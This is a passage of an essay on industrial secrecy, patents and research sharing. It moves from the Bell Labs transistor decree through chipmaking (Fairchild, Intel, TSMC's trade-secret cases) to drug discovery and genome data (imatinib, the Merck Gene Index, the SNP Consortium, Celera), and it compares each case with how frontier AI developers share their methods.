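Young and small companies and individual inventors benefited most. Their citations rose by 32%, while those of other firms rose by 6%, too little to distinguish from chance. Large firms had already found it easier to get a licence, because they often had patents to trade with AT&T.

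Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was supposed to open up. AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was useless without a market for the product. The journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

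The decree also did not add to the growth in citations to the transistor patents. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access and teaching mattered more than the royalty rate. However, the royalty had already fallen to 2%, so the case gives little evidence of what effect a high royalty would have had.

Taking patents from a successful laboratory could discourage research, and Works in Progress argues that the decree probably did so at large companies. But Bell Labs kept growing, from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, though it concentrated more on telecommunications. A company without AT&T's regulated income might have reacted differently.

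### Are AI companies like Bell Labs?

Bell Labs is still a popular model for research, as in Gertner's *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026). In 2020, Works in Progress described Google, which then had 1,700 AI researchers, as a possible return of the great industrial laboratory.

The comparison fit Google better then than it does now. Like AT&T, Google could use its inventions to improve services it already sold, and publishing them did not seem to threaten its advertising business. That changed once chatbots began to compete with its search engine.

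| Condition | AT&T in the early 1950s | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from competitors | Regulated monopoly | Strong competition, though Google has other large businesses |
| Main use of the technology | Its own telephone network | Products for sale |
| Gains from outsiders' improvements | Better and cheaper parts | Better methods and new uses, but also stronger rivals |
| Government as a customer | Bought much of the industry's early output | One customer among many |
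| Antitrust pressure | Lawsuit that included refusal to license patents | Mostly about other businesses |

The most important of these conditions was that few of those who gained from AT&T's research were its rivals, so AT&T could let them gain. OpenAI and Anthropic lack this condition. They sell access to their models, so a competitor that learns their methods can take their customers. In *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, a study of the decline of corporate laboratories, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) expect companies to keep investing in research where they can limit what rivals gain from it.

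AI companies also face less antitrust pressure to share their methods. An American judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but that case concerned how Google distributed its search engine, not whether it withheld AI research.

Like Bell, AI developers have an interest in outside ideas. Their models have far more uses than one company can explore, and academics still invent methods that the companies adopt. But developers can get some of this benefit without publishing their methods, by letting customers build products on a model over the internet. Bell had to hand over a physical transistor, and a buyer who wanted to make more needed to know how.

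The 1951 symposium may be the most useful precedent for AI methods that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Bell taught a selected audience of several hundred, rather than publishing everything or keeping it all inside the company. An AI developer could do the same with vetted researchers or government experts. Keeping such an audience from helping competitors would be harder, because some of its members might later work for one.

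If a government instead forced AI companies to license their methods, the results of the 1956 decree suggest that firms in other industries would benefit most. A would-be competitor to OpenAI or Google would still need enormous computing power and a way to reach customers, just as telephone makers needed someone to connect their phones.

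## Chip manufacturing from Fairchild to TSMC

William Shockley, who had led the transistor group at Bell Labs, opened his own laboratory in California in 1956. The next year, eight of his researchers quit and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Bell had taught its methods to licensees for a fee, but in California, engineers who changed jobs took much of the know-how with them.

### What a microscope shows

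The sensitive parts of early transistors were exposed to dirt and moisture. Jean Hoerni, one of the eight, proposed covering them with a permanent layer of silicon dioxide. In his "planar" process, which still shapes chip manufacturing, the factory opens small windows in this layer, adds chosen impurities to the silicon through them, and covers the surface again. His colleague Robert Noyce realised that metal wires could run across the flat surface and connect many transistors on one piece of silicon. Fairchild applied for patents on both inventions in 1959 and licensed them to other companies.

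A chip made this way is open to anyone with the right equipment. An analyst strips off one layer at a time, photographs each and traces the wires. A slice through the chip also shows the size and shape of the transistors and most of their materials. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, had made its processor with a 7-nanometre process. (Such numbers are now names for generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

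TechInsights could not tell from the phone how many chips SMIC had thrown away for each good one. The share of good chips, called the yield, depends on a recipe of a thousand or more steps that takes about three months. Some layers are removed along the way, and the finished chip keeps little trace of the temperatures, gas mixtures and cleaning methods used. Small errors add up. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in 1,000, only 37% of the chips survive (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If each step ruins one in 10,000, 90% survive.

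A chipmaker may not know which details of its own process matter. When Intel moved a process to a new factory, it followed a rule called "Copy Exactly!" and reproduced the equipment and settings as closely as it could, down to the pipes, because a change that seemed harmless might lower the yield.

| Knowledge | Can a buyer get it from the chip? | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the circuits | Yes | A special right created in 1984; patents on some circuits |
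| Structure and materials of the transistors | Mostly | Patents, after which firms often publish |
| Manufacturing recipe | Hardly | Secrecy |
| Yield and causes of defects | No | Secrecy |

A patent is also more useful when the invention is visible in the chip under a microscope. A company can buy a rival's chip and look for its own transistor design, but it can't inspect the rival's factory to see whether it uses the company's cleaning method. Patenting that method might do more to teach competitors how to use it than to stop them from using it.

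It can be worth keeping a material secret for a few months even if the finished chip will reveal it. In January 2007, Intel announced that it would replace the usual materials in part of its transistors with a hafnium compound and metals it declined to name. Analysts could identify the metals once the chips went on sale that November.

### Why Intel had no research laboratory

Fairchild's founders and managers kept leaving to start companies. Hoerni left in 1961, and Noyce and Gordon Moore, the former head of Fairchild's laboratory, founded Intel in 1968. That year Federico Faggin and colleagues at Fairchild developed a way to make the transistor's gate from silicon instead of aluminium, which made chips faster and more reliable. Faggin described the method at a conference in October. Intel was selling memory chips with silicon gates by 1969, while Fairchild was slow to use the method. Faggin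 moved to Intel in 1970.

Secrecy would not have helped Fairchild much, since the people at Intel already knew the laboratory's work. Moore thought Fairchild's main problem was getting ideas out of its own laboratory. In "Some Personal Perspectives on Research in the Semiconductor Industry" (1996), he recalled that this became harder as the production engineers became more competent, because they wanted to rework whatever the laboratory sent them. Ideas Fairchild could not absorb often ended up in new companies.

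At Intel, Moore and Noyce therefore did without a separate research laboratory. Engineers developed new processes on the production line, which interfered with production but avoided having to transfer the processes from a laboratory. Under what Moore called a principle of minimum information, they guessed the answer to a problem, tried it, and studied the problem further only if the guess failed. Moore acknowledged that this would not produce the deep understanding found in good scientific papers. Intel looked largely to universities and other companies' laboratories for that understanding.

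Intel's policy led it to publish less science, mainly because it did less. The policy also depended on others paying for research. If every chip company had copied Intel in 1968, they would soon have had fewer outside ideas to use.

Engineers spread know-how through what became Silicon Valley by changing jobs. AnnaLee Saxenian reports in *Regional Advantage* (1994) that annual staff turnover at electronics firms there exceeded 35% in the 1970s. Engineers also met former colleagues in bars such as the Wagon Wheel in Mountain View and phoned them for help with production problems. Those who helped could expect help later. California law encouraged job changes because most agreements not to work for a competitor had been unenforceable there since 1872. Employers could still sue over stolen secrets, and did so more readily as the industry matured. In 1981, Intel sued Seeq, a company founded by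 former Intel staff.

### The right to study a rival's chip

By then Intel and others were also complaining that copyists photographed their chips and sold near-identical ones. Patents seldom helped, because a layout can take years of work without containing anything inventive enough to patent. Congress responded with the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. It gives the owners of an original layout exclusive rights to it for ten years if they register it within two years of first selling the chip.

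The act explicitly allows reverse engineering. A competitor may photograph a protected chip to analyse it, and may use what it learns in its own layout, as long as that layout is also original. Chipmakers had told Congress that they routinely studied each other's products, and few wanted to stop.

Courts then had to distinguish studying a rival's chip from copying it. Engineers who do their own design work usually leave behind sketches, calculations and failed attempts. When Brooktree, a small California firm, sued the chipmaker AMD, AMD produced such records to show that it had spent years on the work. But the jury found that AMD had copied a small memory cell that appeared thousands of times on the chip. In 1992 an appeals court upheld the verdict and damages of about $25 million, part of which was for patent infringement.

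Few similar lawsuits followed. The act does not protect manufacturing processes, which soon made simple copying harder anyway. Designers increasingly had to fit a layout to a particular factory's process, so a layout copied from photographs might not work in another factory.

### Patents as bargaining chips

In surveys from 1983 and 1994, research managers at chip companies ranked patents among the least effective ways to profit from research. According to the National Academies' *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003), they relied more on lead time, secrecy and skill in design or manufacturing. Yet chip companies were patenting more than ever, even though a patent takes years to obtain and the chip may be out of date by then.

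Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The patent paradox revisited*, tried to explain this by interviewing people in the industry and analysing the patents of 95 American chip firms from 1979 to 1995. The firms obtained about 0.3 patents per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in 1982 and about 0.6 in 1992, so growth in research alone does not explain the rise in patenting.

A chip manufacturer may need hundreds of inventions that belong to other companies, and cannot find them all before it builds a factory. By the 1990s a new factory could cost a billion dollars. Once it was running, any patent owner who persuaded a court to stop production could demand far more than the patent was worth, because the manufacturer could no longer cheaply design around the invention.

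This threat grew in the 1980s. In 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court for patent cases, which made patents easier to enforce. In 1986 Texas Instruments sued eight Japanese firms and one Korean firm over memory chips. By 1993 it had earned more than $1.8 billion in royalties, according to Grindley and Teece (1997).

A manufacturer accused of infringing a rival's patents could defend itself by holding patents that the rival needed. Suppose firm A sells $2 billion of chips a year, firm B sells $1 billion, and each would owe the other 2% of its sales in royalties. A would owe $40 million and B $20 million, so they could license each other's patents and A would pay the $20 million difference. Without patents of its own, A would pay the full $40 million. A might therefore file patents that it never expects to use against a copyist.

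Hall and Ziedonis's main evidence for their explanation is the "patent portfolio races" they found among the firms with the most expensive factories, which had the most to fear from a court order. Other economists credited much of the general rise in American patenting to more innovation and better management of research (Hall 2004, *Exploring the Patent Explosion*). Those causes probably raised chip patenting too, but they don't explain why owning a costly factory should matter so much.

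Firms that only designed chips used patents differently because they had no factories to protect. A patent could help them convince investors or keep imitators away. Hall and Ziedonis conclude that stronger patent rights made it easier for these firms to enter the industry.

A chipmaker cannot use its own patents to bargain with a patent owner that makes nothing and so needs no licence in return. In June 2026 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was awaiting an initial ruling in an American patent case about its 7-nanometre and newer processes. *Republican lawmakers urge federal agency to block imports of infringing TSMC chips* (James, 2026) traces five of the patents in that case to UMC, another Taiwanese manufacturer. According to Focus Taiwan's *Two firms accusing TSMC suspected of being 'patent trolls'* (2026), the head of Taiwan's patent office suspected that two firms suing TSMC were "patent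 trolls", which buy patents in order to sue.

These cross-licences often cover whole patent portfolios but need not include any know-how, so two chipmakers can be licensed to use all of each other's patented inventions and still keep their process recipes secret from each other.

### Conferences and SEMATECH

Chip companies also share a good deal of information with one another in public. At the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2024, TSMC presented a paper on its 2-nanometre process about a year before mass production began. It described the new shape of the transistors, gave the density of the memory cells, and reported that chips would use about 30% less power than the previous generation at the same speed. But it left out basic dimensions, such as the spacing between transistors, that companies had often reported at earlier meetings. The industry analyst Scotten Jones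 complained that the paper contained little technical detail.

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. It has to convince those companies to use its process early, because they spend years designing a product for one process. Customers who need exact dimensions and design rules get them under confidentiality agreements. The public paper advertises the process to customers and recruits. Competitors can learn from it what to aim for, but little about how to achieve it.

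For a time American chipmakers tried to share more than that. Fourteen of them founded SEMATECH in 1987, when Japanese firms were taking over the memory market, and the Defense Department paid about half its budget, or $100 million a year. The members were supposed to develop manufacturing processes together, but they were reluctant to bring their best ones, so SEMATECH soon turned to the machines they all bought from equipment suppliers. It helped the suppliers improve and test these machines, and it set common standards for them.

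Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated that SEMATECH membership led companies to cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year, or 9%. They took this as a sign that members were duplicating less work. American chipmakers recovered in the same period, but it is hard to know how much SEMATECH contributed, because Japanese firms also faced a trade agreement and new Korean competitors, and Intel had moved from memory to processors.

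From the early 1990s the industry also published roadmaps, which became international later in the decade and continued until 2016. They listed the dimensions, materials and equipment that chipmakers would need in each future year, and marked the problems nobody yet knew how to solve. This helped suppliers and universities choose which problems to work on. A company revealed little by agreeing that everyone would need a better insulator in five years, as long as it kept secret any insulator it had already found.

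### TSMC's court cases

TSMC has more reason than most chip companies to guard its production methods. It does not sell chips of its own design, so customers come to it mainly for its manufacturing.

In 2003 TSMC sued SMIC, founded in Shanghai three years earlier, for infringing its patents and taking its trade secrets. SMIC had hired more than a hundred TSMC employees. It agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million, but TSMC sued again the next year, accusing SMIC of still using the secrets. In 2009 a California jury sided with TSMC on 61 of 65 disputed secrets. SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and gave TSMC shares and warrants worth about a tenth of the company.

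SMIC became China's leading chipmaker despite the settlement. But TSMC stayed well ahead, probably more because of its continued research than because of the money or the court's protection.

The most serious recent case involved Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which supplies TSMC with machines for etching patterns into silicon. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the subsidiary's marketing division. Between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked engineers still at TSMC for confidential information about its 2-nanometre process, which he photographed. Prosecutors said he wanted to help his new employer improve its machines and win more of TSMC's orders (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case*, 2026). TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities in July 2025.

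Taiwan strengthened its National Security Act in 2022 to cover "national core key technologies", and the verdicts of April 2026 were the first convictions under the new rules (Bruyas 2026, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*).

| Defendant | Sentence | Status at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, formerly of TSMC | 10 years | Final |
| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC engineer | 6 years | Final |
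| Wu Ping-chun, TSMC engineer | 3 years | Final |
| Ko Yi-ping, TSMC engineer | 2 years | Final |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron employee who deleted evidence | 10 months, suspended | Under appeal |
| Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary | Fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended if it pays TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million | Final |

The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, and the company and the other two engineers had not appealed, according to a Chinese-language report by 謝 (2026), *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*.

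Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the information reached anyone else. If it did not, TSMC may have lost little, since its supplier was trying to build better machines for TSMC. But equipment makers also sell to TSMC's competitors, and an improvement made for one customer can later benefit them all.

TSMC's case against Lo Wei-jen is harder to judge. Lo, a senior vice president who had helped bring three generations of chips into production, retired in 2025 and joined Intel that October. TSMC sued in November, relying partly on a noncompete agreement. It claimed only a "high probability" that Lo would use or pass on its secrets, or was already doing so, according to The Standard's *TSMC files lawsuit against former executive on security concerns*. Reuters' *Taiwan Raids Home of Executive in TSMC-Intel Dispute* (2025) reports that investigators searched his homes and seized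 computers, and that Intel denied the accusation.

In February 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court let TSMC freeze up to NT$750 million of Lo's assets if it first put up NT$250 million as security. A later order in the case, *民事裁定 115年度民聲字第12號* (2026), sets out these terms. The freeze keeps money available for possible damages but is not a ruling on whether Lo leaked anything. In July, 陳 and 陶 (2026) reported in *羅唯仁涉台積電「營業祕密」 工研院榮譽院士資訊全摘除* that a Taiwanese research institute had removed Lo from its list of honorary fellows, but they mentioned no verdict.

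A California employer could hardly have used the agreement this way, but Taiwanese courts enforce such agreements within limits. In 2015 they barred Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By 2017 he was helping to run SMIC.

In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also charged a former TSMC deputy manager with trying to take core technology to China. They allege that he and a man from Hong Kong planned to set up a materials-analysis company there and recruit TSMC's staff. They accuse him of stealing 21 confidential items and want a seven-year sentence, according to 吳 (2026), in *台積電前副理淪共諜！「藍海計畫」竊21件機密 遭起訴求刑7年*.

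Some of the secrets concern older technology. In another criminal case, TSMC asked the court to keep details of a 0.13-micron process confidential. That generation dates from about 2001, though TSMC has since adapted it for chips that control electrical power. According to the court's order, *刑事裁定 115年度刑營秘聲字第7號* (2026), TSMC argued that the details would let a competitor copy its experience and learn faster. TSMC had an obvious interest in saying so, but older processes do stay in production for decades, and a latecomer can save money by avoiding mistakes others have already made.

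### When a recipe hides a danger

Laws on core technology can also keep safety information secret. South Korea also has such a law, and it affected a long dispute about Samsung's chip factories, where some workers had developed leukaemia and other serious illnesses. Former workers and their families wanted Samsung's reports on workplace chemicals to support compensation claims. In 2018 the labour ministry decided to release some of these reports, but Samsung objected that they would reveal how it made chips. A government panel found that the reports did contain national core technology, and an appeals commission blocked their release.

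Later that year Samsung apologised for not managing the health risks properly and agreed to a compensation scheme. The agreement did not settle which chemicals, if any, had caused a particular worker's illness. Samsung's objection may have been partly justified, since a list of the chemicals a factory uses, and where it uses them, can help a competitor, but a doctor might need the same list. An independent expert could have examined it in confidence, which would have protected Samsung's manufacturing process without leaving workers to prove their claims without that evidence.

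### How close is the match to AI?

Chipmaking resembles frontier AI more closely than the earlier industries do. In both industries, products depend on long processes with many small improvements, a new generation arrives before a patent is much use, and staff often move between competitors. An open-weight model is a little like a chip on the market, since anyone can examine it but not the process used to make it.

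The GPT-4 technical report, like TSMC's conference paper, gives results but leaves out most of the method. Chip companies have kept most of their methods secret for decades while remaining profitable and inventive, so such secrecy need not stop an industry from progressing. But they could also rely on universities, shared suppliers and public roadmaps. AI developers share suppliers of chips and computing power and have a large body of open software, but they have no comparable roadmap.

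Chip secrets are also harder for a rival to use than AI secrets. A thief who has TSMC's recipe still needs a factory costing tens of billions of dollars and the same machines, and must then adjust every step. An AI training method is mostly software and may work as well on a rival's computers as on its inventor's. A departing researcher can explain some of the most valuable ideas in a few sentences. Using them at the frontier still takes enormous computing power, but several rivals already have it. Frontier AI developers may therefore have more reason to keep secrets than chipmakers do, and more difficulty keeping them.

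SEMATECH's members would not pool their recipes, but they did work together on equipment that all of them needed. AI developers could similarly collaborate on tools for testing models or securing their weights, which would help every company without revealing how any of them trains its models. However, SEMATECH needed a foreign threat and a large government subsidy to start, and AI developers might need something similar.

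## Drug discovery and genome data

A drug company can publish the exact structure of its best-selling molecule and still keep competitors out for years, whereas a chipmaker that published its manufacturing process would help its rivals catch up. Patents protect most drugs effectively because they are small molecules with an exact formula, so a competitor that makes the patented molecule can hardly argue that it is a different one.

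The patent's owner will also find out about a copy, because regulators require a company to state what its medicine contains and the label names the active ingredient. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a generic copy before the patent expires must notify the owner. An AI developer that uses a rival's training method doesn't have to tell anyone, and the method may not be detectable from the finished model.

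### From patent to generic copy

Imatinib, which Novartis sells as Gleevec or Glivec, treats a form of leukaemia by blocking the faulty enzyme that drives the disease. The drug came from Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss company that later became part of Novartis.

| Date | Event | Time since filing |
|---|---|---|
| April 1992 | Ciba-Geigy applies for a patent in Switzerland | |
| October 1993 | The European Patent Office publishes the application | 18 months |
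| May 1996 | A journal paper reports that the compound kills leukaemia cells; the United States grants a patent | 4 years |
| June 1998 | The first patient takes the drug in a trial | 6 years |
| May 2001 | American regulators approve it | 9 years |
| July 2015 | American patent protection ends | 23 years |
| February 2016 | The first generic copy goes on sale in the United States | Nearly 24 years |

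The American patent would have expired in May 2013. The government added 586 days to make up for time lost to trials and official review, and another six months because Novartis had tested the drug in children. The first generic manufacturer then waited until February 2016 to start selling its version, under a settlement with Novartis.

Rivals could read about imatinib more than seven years before it went on sale. Its patent did not stop them from looking for other molecules that block the same enzyme, and Bristol-Myers Squibb brought one to market in 2006. But Novartis was the only company selling imatinib in the United States for over 14 years.

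Imatinib reached patients quickly. *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Cockburn and Henderson, 2001) puts the average time from a company's discovery to a usable drug at 12 to 14 years. A company that filed for a patent on discovery would then have only six to eight years of protected sales, before any extension.

AI models have much shorter commercial lives than drugs. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. A patent application filed the day training ended would normally have become public in February 2024, and the patent would have expired about 17 years after GPT-4 left ChatGPT. A method can stay useful longer than any one model, as the Transformer has, so a patent might still be worth having if a developer could tell who was using its method.

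### Why drug companies rewarded publishing

Patents made it safer for drug companies to publish, but until the 1970s most had little need to take part in academic science. They relied on "random screening", testing thousands of compounds without knowing how a successful one worked. To find a treatment for high blood pressure, a company might inject hundreds of compounds into rats with the condition and see which rats improved.

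By 1972 John Laragh and his collaborators had clarified the chain of reactions that regulates blood pressure. Companies could then look for a compound that blocked one enzyme in that chain, and test candidates in a dish instead of in rats. Squibb's chemists used this approach in 1977 to make captopril, the first of a very successful class of drugs.

Companies that wanted to work like this needed scientists who could follow academic research as it happened. Some began to promote researchers partly on their reputation among outside scientists, which gave those researchers a strong reason to publish. *The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 1999) explains that this helped firms recruit good scientists and stay in touch with academics. Journal reviewers also did some of the judging for managers who could not easily assess increasingly specialised work themselves.

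Interviewers had earlier rated how far each company in a small sample used publications in its promotion decisions. Companies that adopted science-driven methods after the late 1970s had substantially more productive research, yet many competitors were slow to copy them. Cockburn and colleagues found that, for more than ten years, a firm's starting position predicted how much its researchers published. To adopt the methods, a company had to hire different people and change how it rewarded its existing staff. The mix of drugs it sold also mattered, since the new methods brought benefits earliest in a few fields, such as heart disease.

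Ties to universities were also associated with better results. Cockburn and Henderson (1997), in *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, found that firms whose scientists more often wrote papers with publicly funded researchers obtained more important patents per research dollar. The academic ties may not have caused all of this advantage, because a firm with excellent scientists would attract academic co-authors and probably discover more drugs anyway.

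The history of individual drugs also suggests that companies needed outside science. Two industry experts picked the 21 drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992 that had changed treatment the most. According to Cockburn and Henderson, companies developed only five of them with essentially no input from publicly funded research.

AI companies that also attracted academics by letting them publish had nothing like a drug patent to protect their products once the papers became commercially valuable.

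### Why large drug firms later published less

Rafols, Hopkins and colleagues (2012), in *Big Pharma, little science?*, counted the papers published by 15 large European and American drug firms from 1995 to 2009. The total, including papers from subsidiaries and acquired companies, fell by 9% while research spending rose steeply. Other scientists in the same fields published more, so the firms' share of papers in those fields fell from about 5% to 4%.

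Greater secrecy was probably not the main cause of the fall in papers. Papers under the parent firms' own names rose by 8%, so the fall came from the subsidiaries and acquired companies. Firms often closed the laboratories of companies they bought, as Pfizer did with those of Searle, Upjohn and Warner-Lambert.

The large firms also relied more on outside research. Sanofi-Aventis went from publishing about 1,200 papers a year to about 400, and reported in 2011 that 64% of the projects it was developing had started elsewhere. Across all 15 firms, the share of papers written with outside partners rose from 62% in 1998 to 72% in 2009. Company scientists were first authors on 43% of these joint papers in 1998 and 35% in 2009.

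Firms also published less basic biology and chemistry and more clinical research, which they can use to persuade doctors and regulators. By the time a company tests a drug in patients, it has already patented the compound, so it risks little by describing the work.

Rafols and colleagues warn against treating papers as a direct measure of research. A count of papers leaves out results that a company kept secret and work that its staff wrote but published under academics' names. The figures therefore can't rule out that firms became somewhat more secretive about early research, but closures and outsourcing explain the pattern well enough on their own.

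### What drug companies still keep secret

A drug company is most secretive before it files a patent application, because an early disclosure could prevent it from getting the patent. It may put off filing while its chemists make and test related molecules. This keeps the work secret for longer and delays the start of the 20-year patent term, but a competitor may file first.

Companies also say little about many failed projects, such as a group of compounds that damaged the liver in rats. Sharing such results would save the industry money, but each company would mostly be helping its competitors. (Failed trials in patients are a different matter, because they may contain evidence of harm.)

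Manufacturing secrets matter more for biological drugs, such as antibodies and most modern insulin, which companies produce in living cells. These molecules are far larger than ordinary drugs, and cells attach sugars to many of them in patterns that can vary with temperature and nutrients. A competitor can read the protein's sequence in a patent or work it out from the product, but it cannot tell from the product how the manufacturer bred the cells and kept them growing.

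Regulators see much of this information when they approve the drug, but they keep it confidential. A competitor therefore has to develop its own cells and process, then show that its version is similar enough. The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that this would take 8 to 10 years and cost $100 million to $200 million. A generic copy of a small molecule took 3 to 5 years and cost $1 million to $5 million.

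A secret process can protect a drug long after its patents have expired. Premarin, a hormone treatment on sale since 1942, is a mixture extracted from the urine of pregnant mares. Analysing the mixture does not necessarily reveal how to make it, which is also true of many biological drugs. Natural Biologics, a small American company, tried to copy Premarin with help from a retired chemist who had worked for Wyeth, the drug's manufacturer. In 2003 a federal court found that Natural Biologics had stolen Wyeth's trade secrets and permanently barred it from using them.

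Competitors can copy an open-weight AI model exactly, at almost no cost, without knowing how its developer trained it, but nobody can copy a biological drug this way.

### Merck gives away gene data

In the 1990s drug companies had to decide whether to share genome data, which was an input to their research rather than a product. In 1991 Craig Venter, a biologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), began to identify human genes by reading a short stretch of each, 300 to 500 DNA letters long. With automatic machines he could produce nearly a hundred of these "expressed sequence tags" a day. The tags could be used to tell one gene from another but did not show what a gene did.

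The NIH applied for patents on 337 tags in June 1991 and on another 2,375 in February 1992. It also claimed the complete genes the tags belonged to, although nobody had yet read them. James Watson, who ran the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, objected that "virtually any monkey" could do such work. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) points out that many in industry also opposed the applications. Drug companies feared that they would need permission from many patent owners before they could sell a new medicine.

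The patent office rejected the applications, and the NIH gave up on them in 1994. By then private companies were filing far more. Human Genome Sciences, which owned the commercial rights to the work of Venter's new institute, had applied for patents on 9,900 sequences, and its competitor Incyte said it had applied for 40,000.

*Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics* (Eisenberg, 1996) compared three ways companies used genome data before they knew whether they would get patents.

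| Company | Who could use its data | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Sciences | At first one drug company, SmithKline Beecham; academics on strict terms | $125 million over three years, plus royalties |
| Incyte | Eight companies by the summer of 1996 | About $20 million to $25 million each for Pfizer and Upjohn, plus royalties |
| Merck | Anyone | Free; the project cost Merck less than $10 million |

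Academics who wanted unpublished sequences from Human Genome Sciences had to promise it rights to any product they discovered. Incyte gave academics access only if they worked with one of its subscribers.

Merck announced the Merck Gene Index in September 1994. It paid researchers at Washington University in St Louis to produce tags and put them straight into GenBank, a public database. Towards the end of the project, BioWorld reported that the researchers had deposited 366,592 sequences representing 50,605 genes. Humans turned out to have far fewer genes than that, so the project must have counted many genes more than once.

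Merck got a large amount of data for its money because public funds had already paid for much of the university's equipment. A tag was of little use for making drugs until somebody discovered what the gene did, and Merck expected academics to do much of that work. Merck could then use their results to develop and patent small molecules.

Merck may also have acted out of self-interest. Its competitors had spent heavily on private databases, which would be worth less if similar data became free. Sturdy thinks the large drug companies mainly wanted to stop biotechnology firms from gaining power over them. This would explain why companies that depended on patents opposed patents on gene fragments. Eisenberg noted that a research tool for one firm may be an end product for another.

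The chipmaker Nvidia is in a similar position when it gives away AI model weights, because good free models increase demand for its chips. Those models also compete with the ones OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

The companies that sold data survived Merck's release of free data. *Merck's move met with disdain* (BioCentury, 1994) reports that some of them said Merck had acted too late. Seven of Incyte's eight subscribers signed up after Merck's announcement. The companies could add all the public sequences to their own databases, which offered longer sequences and better software. American patent applications were also still confidential, so a company that used a sequence from GenBank could later discover that somebody had already applied to patent it.

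Merck's project also gave opponents of such patents a useful argument. The US patent office granted Incyte a patent on some tags in 1998, but after many objections it adopted stricter rules in 2001 that required applicants to show a "substantial" use for a sequence, beyond using it to find a gene of unknown function. A federal appeals court supported this standard in 2005, when it rejected Monsanto's application for tags from maize.

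### Ten competitors pay for a public map

In the late 1990s, researchers hoped to use single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), the many single-letter differences in people's DNA, to find genes that affect disease or a patient's response to a drug. In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories said it would invest up to $45 million in private SNP databases with the French company Genset. Drug companies might again have to pay for access to basic data.

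In April 1999 ten of them and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, launched the SNP Consortium. According to the consortium's *Program Summary* (1999), each company agreed to pay $3 million, about 7% of the $44 million total, and the Wellcome Trust agreed to pay $14 million. The consortium planned to find 300,000 SNPs within two years and locate at least half of them on the genome. Each company could use the full map.

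Three research centres looked for SNPs by comparing DNA from 24 people of varied ancestry. The consortium then filed provisional patent applications, which established the date of each discovery. It kept the SNPs secret until its researchers had located them on the genome, because outsiders might have used the unfinished data to obtain patents. It planned to turn the applications into a type of registration that published an invention without giving anyone the right to exclude others, which is a form of defensive publication.

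The members paid for data that their competitors would get free, and they could not see it any earlier than anyone else. But a company that waited for others to pay might have got no public map, or got one too late. Russo, in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, describes the alternative as spending tens of millions of dollars to collect the data slowly alone. Buying it from a specialist could also have meant years of royalties and restrictions.

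Several members had first pursued private genome data. SmithKline Beecham had bought exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' data in 1993, and Bristol-Myers Squibb was reportedly planning a private SNP project in 1997. Merck was not one of the ten founders, though it could still use the map. Its head of research strategy had even led an early government discussion about a public SNP database.

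The project easily beat its target, and in February 2001 the consortium and the Human Genome Project published a map of 1.42 million SNPs. Researchers later used these and other SNPs to search the whole genome for variations linked to common diseases. The map did not itself produce new drugs, but it let companies and universities start from the same data without negotiating for it. Companies that sold SNP data eventually accepted that they might as well publish theirs.

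AI developers would find it harder to share training data in this way. A drug company could give up any advantage in SNPs because it expected to patent the medicines it developed with them. An AI developer has no such protection later on, so better data may be one of its main advantages over competitors.

### Celera's two-year restriction

Venter founded another company, Celera, in May 1998 and promised to read the entire human genome within three years. The Human Genome Project had started in 1990 and expected to finish in 2005. After Celera's announcement, the project moved its target to 2003 and decided to release a draft before then. It published new sequences within 24 hours, under rules that its largest laboratories had agreed on in Bermuda in 1996.

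Both groups published drafts in February 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's genome on its website or on a free DVD, after agreeing not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Academics could use it for non-commercial research and publish their results. But companies that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence, and drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory.

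Celera was in effect selling a lead of up to two years, and its customers knew that the public project would read the same genes by 2003. Venter said of the drug companies that signed up, "They didn't want to wait for it."

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) studied what happened to the genes that only Celera had sequenced, which made up 1,682 of the 27,882 known human genes. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers that linked it to a disease or another trait, and checked whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on it.

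By 2009, Celera's genes had been the subject of an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes were part of a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. This comparison is not entirely fair because the public project deliberately started with some medically important genes, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes may have been less interesting. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank to about 20 to 30%.

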